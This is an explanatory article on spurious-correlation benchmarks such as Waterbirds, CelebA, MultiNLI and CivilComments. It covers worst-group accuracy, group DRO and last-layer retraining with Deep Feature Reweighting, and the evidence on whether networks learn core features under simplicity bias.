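# Spurious-correlation benchmarks as a test of what a frozen model has learned

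## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. Most photographs labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, show someone holding the fish, so a classifier can do well on that class by detecting anglers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite that case and a medical one, in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays. Such classifiers score well on new data that resemble the training data, but fail on examples where the correlation does not hold.

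Spurious-correlation benchmarks measure that failure. Each is a labelled dataset with one known misleading feature, so researchers can report accuracy separately for examples that follow the correlation and examples that break it. Researchers first used these benchmarks to compare training methods. Since 2022 they have also used them to examine what a network has learned, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that fail on them often still compute the features needed for the correct answer.

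### A classifier in two parts

The networks in this literature split into a feature extractor and a last linear layer. The extractor, written φ, is everything up to the final layer: a stack of convolutional layers for images, or of transformer layers for text. It turns an input x into a vector φ(x), the representation. The last layer holds one weight vector w and one constant b for each class, and the prediction f(x) is the class k with the highest score:

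f(x) = the class k that maximises wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ

In ResNet-50, the convolutional network used in most of the image experiments, φ(x) has 2,048 entries. A last layer for two classes has about 4,100 parameters, compared with more than 23 million in the extractor, and can only weight and add the entries of φ(x). Suppose one direction in φ(x) tracks the bird in a photograph and another tracks the scenery. The last layer's weights then determine how much each affects the answer. A wrong answer can come from a missing bird direction or from poorly chosen weights, and one cannot tell which from the prediction alone.

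### Why the average loss rewards a misleading feature

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label, such as the bird in a bird-classification task. A spurious feature, such as the background behind the bird, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. This objective does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, so it favours any feature that lowers the loss on most examples.

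*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a synthetic problem in which the trade-off is easy to compute. The label *y* and a spurious attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and *a* equals *y* in 90% of the training examples. Each input has 100 core coordinates, each equal to *y* plus Gaussian noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious coordinates, each equal to *a* plus noise of variance 1.

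Those values determine how well any rule can do on new data with the same proportions. Averaging the core coordinates leaves y plus noise of variance 1, so a rule that uses only them is right about 84% of the time, whether or not a agrees with y. Averaging the spurious coordinates recovers a almost without error, so a rule that uses only them is right 90% of the time overall but never where a and y disagree. The rule with the best average accuracy uses both sets of coordinates and is right 93% of the time overall, 98% where a and y agree and 46% where they disagree. Even with unlimited data, a perfect optimiser of average accuracy would therefore misclassify more than half of the examples where a and y disagree.

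Finite data add a further problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 3,000 such points, giving the exceptional examples extra weight in the loss. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. The large models could memorise the few exceptions in the training set and rely on the spurious coordinates for the rest. When the researchers replaced the spurious coordinates with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse than small ones.

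### Groups and their worst case

A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Minority groups are those in which the usual correlation is broken, and they are usually small. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that a classifier reaches on any group:

worst-group accuracy of f = minimum over groups g of P(f(x) = y | g)

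Researchers compute accuracy on each group in the test set and report the lowest value. Some papers instead report worst-group error, which is one minus this value.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest overall accuracy a classifier can have under any mixture of the groups, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. This guarantee covers only changes in those shares. It no longer applies if the waterbirds themselves start to look different, or if there is a second misleading feature that nobody used to define the groups.

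### The four standard datasets

Most of the literature uses four datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds and divided two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, into groups. The fourth, CivilComments, came into use through WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data. The sizes below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025).

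| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Test examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| | landbird | water background | 184 | 2,225 |
| | waterbird | land background | 56 | 642 |
| | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
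| | blond | male | 1,387 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 6,655 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 40,496 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 886 |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 39,930 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 74,780 |
| | not toxic | identity mentioned | 90,337 | 43,778 |
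| | toxic | no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 6,455 |
| | toxic | identity mentioned | 17,784 | 8,769 |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in CUB, a dataset of bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from a second dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced a rival training method, kept the same three splits.

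At least two papers assign the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four counts in an order that makes 3,498 the number of waterbirds on water and 56 the number of landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. Readers can't detect the error from the 95% rule, which holds under either reading, but they can detect it from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, which gives 4,795 training images in total and names waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56.

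CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labeled by whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is the person's recorded gender. The correlation occurs naturally in the data. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender changes the probability of the label, but "not blond" is the better guess for either gender. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

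In MultiNLI, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and tended to produce contradictions by adding a negation. The spurious feature is the word "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. In the training data, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. The official test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard that uses them does not report accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and made their own split.

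CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity such as a religion, race or gender. In the training set, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, which is the weakest correlation of the four datasets. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into one feature, which gives the four groups in the table. Kirichenko and colleagues follow the WILDS protocol, which treats eight identities separately and takes the minimum accuracy over 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group scores from these two versions are not comparable.

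### A worked example

Take an invented classifier for Waterbirds. It is right on 99.5% of landbirds on land, 85% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%. For the mean, papers in this field usually follow Sagawa and colleagues and weight each group by its share of the training set:

(3,498 × 99.5% + 184 × 85% + 56 × 70% + 1,057 × 97%) ÷ 4,795 = 98.0%

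The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the weight, so their 30% error rate lowers the mean by only about a third of a point. The same classifier's unweighted accuracy on the test set, where backgrounds are evenly split, would be 90.3%, and weighting with the swapped counts would give 96.4%, so a reported mean is hard to interpret without its weights. Worst-group accuracy is 70% under all three weightings. A rule that predicted the type of bird from the background alone would have a weighted mean of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

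Real classifiers show gaps of this kind. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM models trained with standard settings had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, ERM models trained by Kirichenko and colleagues averaged 92.1%, with 55.6% on the worst of the 16 groups. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the gap appeared only on new examples; the models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group.

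### Three questions for one benchmark

Researchers use worst-group accuracy on these datasets to test three different things: whether a trained classifier behaves robustly, whether a training method helps, and whether a frozen representation contains the core feature.

Running a classifier unchanged on the test set shows whether it behaves robustly, but the result applies only to that set of weights, not to ERM in general. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% from an ERM-trained ResNet-50 with standard settings, 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. The ERM models of Kirichenko and colleagues averaged 74.9%. A low score also doesn't prove that the spurious feature caused the errors. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues point out that groups in real datasets can differ in other ways,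 such as how many of their labels are wrong.

Evaluating a training method requires comparing classifiers trained in different ways. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019, minimises the highest average loss of any group instead of the average over all examples, so it needs a group label for every training example. With careful tuning, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Such a comparison is fair only if both classifiers start from the same pretrained network and receive similar tuning. It should also account for how much group information each method uses, since *Just Train Twice* needs group labels only on the validation set, to choose its settings. A gain in worst-group accuracy may come from a better feature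 extractor or only from better weights in the last layer, and the accuracy alone does not show which.

To tell those two possibilities apart, the experimenter freezes the extractor, fits a new last layer on data in which every group is equally represented, and measures worst-group accuracy again. Kirichenko and colleagues call the result decoded accuracy. The new layer acts as a linear probe, a linear classifier used to find out what can be read from a representation. If decoded accuracy is high, some weighted sum of the entries of φ(x) separates the classes in every group, however badly the original classifier did. A low value is harder to interpret. The core feature may be absent, it may be present in a form that no linear layer can use, or there may be too little balanced data to find the right weights.

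## How last-layer retraining tests a frozen model

Decoded accuracy depends on both the frozen network and how the experimenter fits the new last layer. The standard procedure is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022 as a way to repair classifiers trained with ERM that takes little compute.

Refitting only the classifier comes from older work on long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the examples. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a network in the usual way, froze its extractor and retrained the last layer while sampling every class equally often. On a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 images per class, this raised accuracy from 44.4% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning the extractor along with the classifier gave 46.3% to 48.8%. Researchers still build on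 the method, as in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026).

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set of each benchmark as the reweighting set, and proceed as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels. For Waterbirds they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 passes through the data. For the two text datasets they gave BERT, a pretrained transformer, five passes.
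2. Remove the last layer and compute φ(x) once for every validation and test example. The extractor does not change again, so the remaining steps work on stored vectors.
3. Standardise each entry of φ(x): subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the statistics of the reweighting data.
4. Subsample the reweighting set to equal group sizes. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
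5. Fit a logistic regression with an l1 penalty, which pushes weights to exactly zero.
6. Tune the strength of that penalty, the only hyper-parameter. Fit on half of the validation set with each of seven strengths, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half.
7. Refit on the whole validation set with the chosen strength. Do this ten times, each time with a new random draw from the larger groups, and average the ten sets of weights.
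8. Attach the averaged layer to the frozen extractor and measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

Step 4 discards a lot of data. The MultiNLI validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs, but only 613 of them are entailments with a negation, so a subset balanced across the six groups has 3,678 pairs, or 4% of the total. On Waterbirds, about 500 images remain. In CivilComments the groups overlap, so Kirichenko and colleagues assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

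### The objective, and why balance changes the answer

For two classes, a single weight vector w and constant b are enough. Let yᵢ be +1 or −1, let zᵢ be the standardised representation of example i, and let B be the balanced subset. Each fit solves

minimise over w and b: ‖w‖₁ + C · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))), summed over all i in B

The first term, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The second is the logistic loss, which is close to zero when the layer classifies an example correctly by a wide margin and grows steadily as the layer gets the example more wrong. C sets the balance between the two terms, and a small C means a strong penalty on the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues try values from 0.01 to 1.

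This is nearly the same loss that ERM minimises, so the different outcome must come from the data. Suppose the bird and the background each have their own direction in φ(x), and the bird direction alone gives every example a margin yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b) of 1. The loss per example is then 0.313. Adding some weight to the background direction raises the margin to 2 where background and label agree, which lowers the loss to 0.127, and reduces the margin to 0 where they disagree, which raises the loss to 0.693. In the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of birds are on the matching background, the average loss falls to 0.155, so ERM gains by using the background. In a balanced set the average loss rises to 0.410, so minimising it favours leaving the background out.

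*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that a single entry of φ(x) in a real representation can encode both core and spurious information. The new layer then has to either keep that entry, including some information about the background, or drop it and lose some information about the bird. The paper proposes also retraining the pooling step just before the last layer, because the bird and background still occupy different positions in the image at that point.

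The new classifier has no more capacity than the old one. Standardising only shifts and rescales the entries of φ(x), and the average of ten linear rules is also linear, so the result can be written as one last layer of the original size. Any improvement comes from different weights on the same features.

### Results on the four benchmarks

The main results from 2022–23 compare DFR with ERM and with group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss during training. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy weighted by the groups' shares of the training set.

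| | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1% | 91.4 / 93.5% | 92.9 / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3% | 88.9 / 92.9% | 88.3 / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8% | 77.7 / 81.4% | 74.7 / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1% | 69.9 / 88.9% | 70.1 / 87.2% |
| Group labels used | none | training set; validation set for tuning | validation set, for tuning and fitting |

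Replacing the last layer, as DFR does, raises worst-group accuracy by 41 points on CelebA, 18 on Waterbirds, 15 on CivilComments and 9 on MultiNLI. DFR roughly matches group DRO, which trains the entire network to raise worst-group accuracy. DFR trails by 0.6 points on CelebA, which is about one more misclassified photograph of a blond man. Group DRO has a clear lead only on MultiNLI, where it is 3 points ahead.

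The two methods use different information. Group DRO relies on group labels for the training set, 162,770 of them on CelebA alone. DFR needs no training-set group labels, but it fits weights on the validation data, which group DRO uses only to choose its settings. Spread Spurious Attribute is a closer match to DFR because it uses the labelled validation set to infer group labels for the training set. In the same comparison, it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR is well ahead on Waterbirds, level on CivilComments and slightly behind on CelebA and MultiNLI.

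Mean accuracy falls by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI. Some loss is to be expected, because a classifier that ignores the background gives up a clue that is correct for 95% of the weight in the Waterbirds mean. Someone who was sure that new data would have the same proportions as the training data would do better to keep the ERM classifier. (The size of the loss on CelebA is a little uncertain, because the paper gives DFR's mean as 91.3% in the main results and 89.6% in an ablation.)

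### Choices that move the score

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the procedure one part at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFR as described | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Balanced subset of the training data instead of held-out data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| No l1 regularisation | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Held-out data, but balanced sampling instead of subsampling | 89.2% | 67.7% |
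| Last two layers retrained from scratch | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers retrained from scratch | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers retrained from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

**Held-out or reused data.** The extractor has already been fitted to the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and it represents those 56 differently from new waterbirds on land. A last layer retrained on the same images is therefore fitted to a different distribution of features from the one at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by projecting the Waterbirds representations onto the two directions in which they vary most. Minority examples from the validation set overlapped with those from the test set, while minority examples from the training set were visibly displaced.

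The Waterbirds comparison alone is inconclusive because reuse also leaves less data: 4 × 56 = 224 images instead of about 500. MultiNLI is better evidence, since reuse gives 71.5% and held-out data 74.7%, even though the training set has 1,521 examples per group and the validation set only 613. On CivilComments, reuse gives 58.0% and held-out data 70.1%. When the researchers kept minority examples out of the extractor's training and saved them for the last layer, the CelebA result rose from 80.7% to 89.0% with no extra data.

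Hill and colleagues found no gain over ERM from a held-out set with the same group balance as the training set, so fresh data alone are not enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends setting the reweighting set aside before training, but warns that it may contain very few examples when data are scarce and the correlation is strong.

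DFR balances the groups by subsampling, which discards examples from the larger ones. Balanced sampling instead keeps every example and draws from each group equally often, so minority examples repeat many times. On CelebA it scores 20 points lower than DFR. Other differences could explain part of that gap, because the balanced-sampling version was also trained by ordinary gradient descent for ten epochs, without DFR's l1 penalty or averaging. But DFR without the penalty still reaches 86.0% on CelebA, so the penalty can't explain most of the gap. On Waterbirds the evidence for subsampling is weak, because DFR without the penalty scores 87.7%, slightly below balanced sampling. The Waterbirds validation set is already fairly balanced, so subsampling has less imbalance to correct.

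Balancing by class does much worse than either. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the 2019 classifier retraining method of Kang and colleagues, which reached 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA. That method reuses the training data and equalises the number of landbirds and waterbirds, but most waterbirds are still on water.

**The l1 penalty.** On Waterbirds, the new layer takes 2,048 features and is trained on about 500 examples. With more features than examples, some choice of weights will almost always classify the whole reweighting set correctly, but many such choices will do badly on new images. The l1 penalty pushes the layer towards using few features. It adds 5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA.

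The type of penalty matters too. Suppose 50 standardised entries of φ(x) all track the background and one tracks the bird. A layer can move the score by one unit through the background by putting a weight of 1/50 on each of the 50 entries. The l2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is then 0.02, compared with 1 for the same effect through the bird. The l1 penalty is 1 in both cases. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general form of this bias. L2-regularised probes favour directions in which the representation varies a lot, and spurious features are often thought to lie along these directions. Standardising leaves the bias in place because the entries remain correlated, whereas whitening removes both the correlations and the bias. Holstege and colleagues find that whitening can also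 improve DFR, so step 3 of the procedure may not be the best available choice.

A single last-layer fit on CelebA gives about 85%. Averaging three fits raises this to 88.6%, and further fits add little. Each fit uses only a small random sample of the larger groups, so averaging reduces the effect of which examples were drawn. All ten fits use the same few examples from the smallest group, so averaging can't correct the result if those examples are unrepresentative.

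Retraining the last two layers does about as well as retraining only the last, and going deeper makes things worse. Retraining only the last layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds in this experiment, slightly different from the 92.9% in the main results. Retraining all layers gave 35.6%, mostly because about 500 images are too few to train a ResNet-50 from random weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead started from the ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the whole network on the balanced validation data, they got 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, each about 4 points below DFR.

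### From repair to measurement

As a repair method, DFR is an alternative to group DRO and other ways of getting a robust classifier, and is judged by the accuracy of the final classifier. The same procedure can measure what a frozen network has learned if the experimenter keeps the procedure fixed and changes only the network. Each network then gets a new last layer, trained on the same reweighting set and tuned the same way, so differences in decoded accuracy reflect differences in the feature extractors, not in the quality of the original last layers.

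The two kinds of score can differ widely. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds ResNet-50 with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation. The worst-group accuracy of the ERM classifiers ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but their decoded accuracy ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. The best ERM classifier had a decoded accuracy of 89.5%, while one whose original score was 3 points lower reached 93.1%. Judging the extractors by their original scores would therefore have exaggerated the differences between them and led to the wrong choice of best extractor.

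In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to test what group DRO improves. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Group DRO's 22-point advantage had disappeared, even though the researchers had tuned group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy. They ran similar comparisons on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite images and chest X-rays, using group DRO where group labels allowed it and two simpler methods that give more weight to rare groups or classes. None of these methods beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points in accuracy after last-layer retraining.

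If group DRO had produced a better representation of the core feature, its advantage should have survived the change of last layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly finds better last-layer weights for features that ERM also learns. In support of this, refitting the last layer did not improve their best group DRO models, which suggests that those models already had near-optimal weights. Refitting did help on the satellite images, but the validation and test photographs there came from later years than the training photographs, so the new layer could also adapt to the change in date.

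Early stopping and weight decay worked in a similar way. Group DRO and the reweighting methods often need early stopping to score well, because their worst-group accuracy falls late in training. Their decoded accuracy was about the same with and without early stopping, so the core feature was still in the representation after the classifier had stopped relying on it. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the highest decoded accuracy of all the settings tried but the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best.

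The procedure can also measure how well the spurious feature can be decoded from the representation. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a layer to predict the background or the person's gender instead of the label, and reported its worst-group accuracy. For many of their networks, gender became harder to decode during training on CelebA, even though it helps to predict hair colour in that dataset. On Waterbirds there was no consistent trend. The researchers suggest that random erasing, an augmentation that blanks out part of each image, pushes a network towards the background, and cite a background score of 91.8% against 91.4% without augmentation. The second figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

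Decoded accuracies are comparable only when the fitting procedure is the same. On Waterbirds, leaving out the l1 penalty lowers the score by 5 points, as much as the spread between the eight extractors above. A high score also does not show where the features came from, because an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%.

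## Whether networks learn the core feature when an easier feature predicts the label

A new last layer can recover the core feature only if the extractor computes it. The extractor may not, because the spurious feature is often easier to learn, and once the network can use it to classify nearly every training example correctly, little loss remains to drive the learning of anything else. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reported networks that ignored a harder feature completely. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that training could make a harder feature less decodable than it had been in the untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) presented their results as contrary to both papers, because they could usually still decode the core feature. Most, but not all, of the disagreement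 comes from differences in what each group measured and how strong a correlation they used.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that separates white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complicated but almost always right. They built datasets in which each feature is a known part of the input, and measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that feature. A coordinate that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A coordinate along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

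One of their synthetic datasets has one simple coordinate and 49 banded ones, and any of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly. Their image dataset stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, pairing every zero with an automobile and every one with a truck. To find out which features a trained network uses, they replaced either the simple feature or all the complex ones in the test examples with values drawn without regard to the label, and left the rest unchanged. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the network's scores separate the classes, to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Randomizing all the complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks were using only the simple one.

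The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In one dataset, 10% of the examples had an uninformative value in the simple coordinate, which limited a linear rule to 95% accuracy, while the banded coordinates still allowed 100%. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, in which the network also trains on inputs altered to cause errors, corrected this.

The definition of simplicity works because the researchers chose the features in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated simplicity bias only on semi-synthetic data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than those in the benchmark experiments.

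Shah and colleagues measured only the network's output, which may not depend on a feature even when the representation still contains it. Hermann and Lampinen examined the internal layers. Each of their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and ResNet-50 on these images, froze the networks, and fitted linear probes to the upper layers.

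Before training, the networks already represented all three features to some degree. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less so, and texture least. The researchers then trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. One of the two always ended up much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In the AlexNet trained on the colour and shape pair, shape was less decodable from two layers than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

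They also built a dataset of 32-bit inputs. Half the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried an XOR feature, which needs a hidden layer and matched the label 90% of the time. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the XOR feature despite predicting the label less reliably. The training set had only 256 examples.

### Waterbirds with the background removed

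Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy on normal images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Normal test images | Background removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
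| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 100% correlation was given no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. On normal images it misclassified most examples in its worst group, but with the background removed it classified birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the networks' score for a whole image was close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird does affect such a network's score, but in the minority groups the background often affects it more.

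The last row gives a reason to read the middle column cautiously. A network trained only on grey backgrounds cannot have learned a correlation between birds and scenery, yet it scored 75.2% on normal images, barely more than the network trained on the standard dataset. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause errors by itself.

When the researchers swapped the roles, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, the results were similar. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The network had relied on the bird to predict the background. This makes Waterbirds a poor test of simplicity bias, since neither feature seems much easier than the other for this network. The networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they could represent many objects before training on these images.

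### Dominoes images and the transfer control

Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, to test features that differ clearly in difficulty. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which a linear rule can tell apart. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the dataset, it shows the digit 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or truck from CIFAR-10. The top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 from random initial weights, so its features could not have come from ImageNet.

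At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, reproducing Shah and colleagues' finding. The classifiers used only the top digit. Blacking out the top half is a less clean test here than removing the background is on Waterbirds. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that uses only the top half may classify a black square as a 1. The researchers therefore also measured decoded accuracy and compared it with the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone, which is roughly the highest decoded accuracy one could expect.

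At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded accuracy almost reached that ceiling on all three datasets. A ResNet-20 trained for 500 passes learned to tell cars from trucks even when the easier feature failed to predict the label in only one training image in a hundred. At 100%, decoded accuracy remained high for the digits and the clothes but was poor for the vehicles.

Decoded accuracy can be high even if the network did not learn the core feature, because filters that detect the strokes of a 0 or a 1 will also respond to the outline of a coat. To measure this effect, the researchers trained networks on the top digits only, with no training signal from the bottom half, and then fitted a last layer to predict the label of the bottom half. Accuracy in this transfer control was 92.5% for the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles.

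At 100% correlation, decoded accuracy for the digits 7 and 9 was 99%, well above the 92.5% for the control, a network that had learned only to tell 0 from 1. The network therefore learned something about the core feature even though the easier feature alone predicted the label. For the clothes and the vehicles, decoded accuracy was about the same as in the control, so a figure around 92% for coats and dresses is not strong evidence that the network learned the core feature. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded accuracy was above the control on all three datasets, so the conclusion that networks learn the core feature is secure at those levels.

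### Stronger correlations on ColorMNIST

ColorMNIST shows in more detail what happens as the correlation approaches 100%. The task has five classes, each a pair of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and each class has its own colour. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the share of training digits that had their class's colour and trained a small convolutional network for five passes over the data. The colours are random in the reweighting and test sets.

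| Share of digits in their class's colour | ERM, worst group | After DFR, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correlation | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the correlation rises from 80% to 95%, the original classifier's accuracy falls by 44 points and decoded accuracy falls by 2, so the damage is almost entirely in the last layer. From 95% to 99.5%, decoded accuracy falls by another 11 points, so the representation itself also gets worse. The original classifiers in the last two rows are equally useless on their worst group, but the new last layer still gets about four in five of those examples right.

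It is unclear how much of the 77.3% comes from learning about digits. The paper gives no transfer control for ColorMNIST, and the Dominoes control shows that filters learned for another purpose can easily separate handwritten digits. A network trained to recognise coloured shapes of any kind might also score fairly high.

### Training without minority groups

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on the standard benchmarks. They trained the extractor on data without the minority groups, then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training set, which includes those groups. The last column repeats the standard DFR results for comparison.

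| | ERM without minority groups | Same extractor, new last layer | Standard DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 70.1% |

After the deletion, every toxic comment in the CivilComments training set mentioned an identity and no non-toxic comment did, so a network could classify the training set perfectly by detecting identity mentions alone. The resulting classifier classified 8.4% of its worst group correctly. Training a new last layer raised that to 66.5%, less than 4 points below standard DFR.

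The experiment is less extreme on CelebA than it sounds, because the researchers removed only the blond men. The remaining data still contained women with and without blond hair, so a network could not predict hair colour from gender alone and had to learn something about hair. On MultiNLI, the deletion made no visible difference to the original classifier, which scores 65.9% when trained on all groups.

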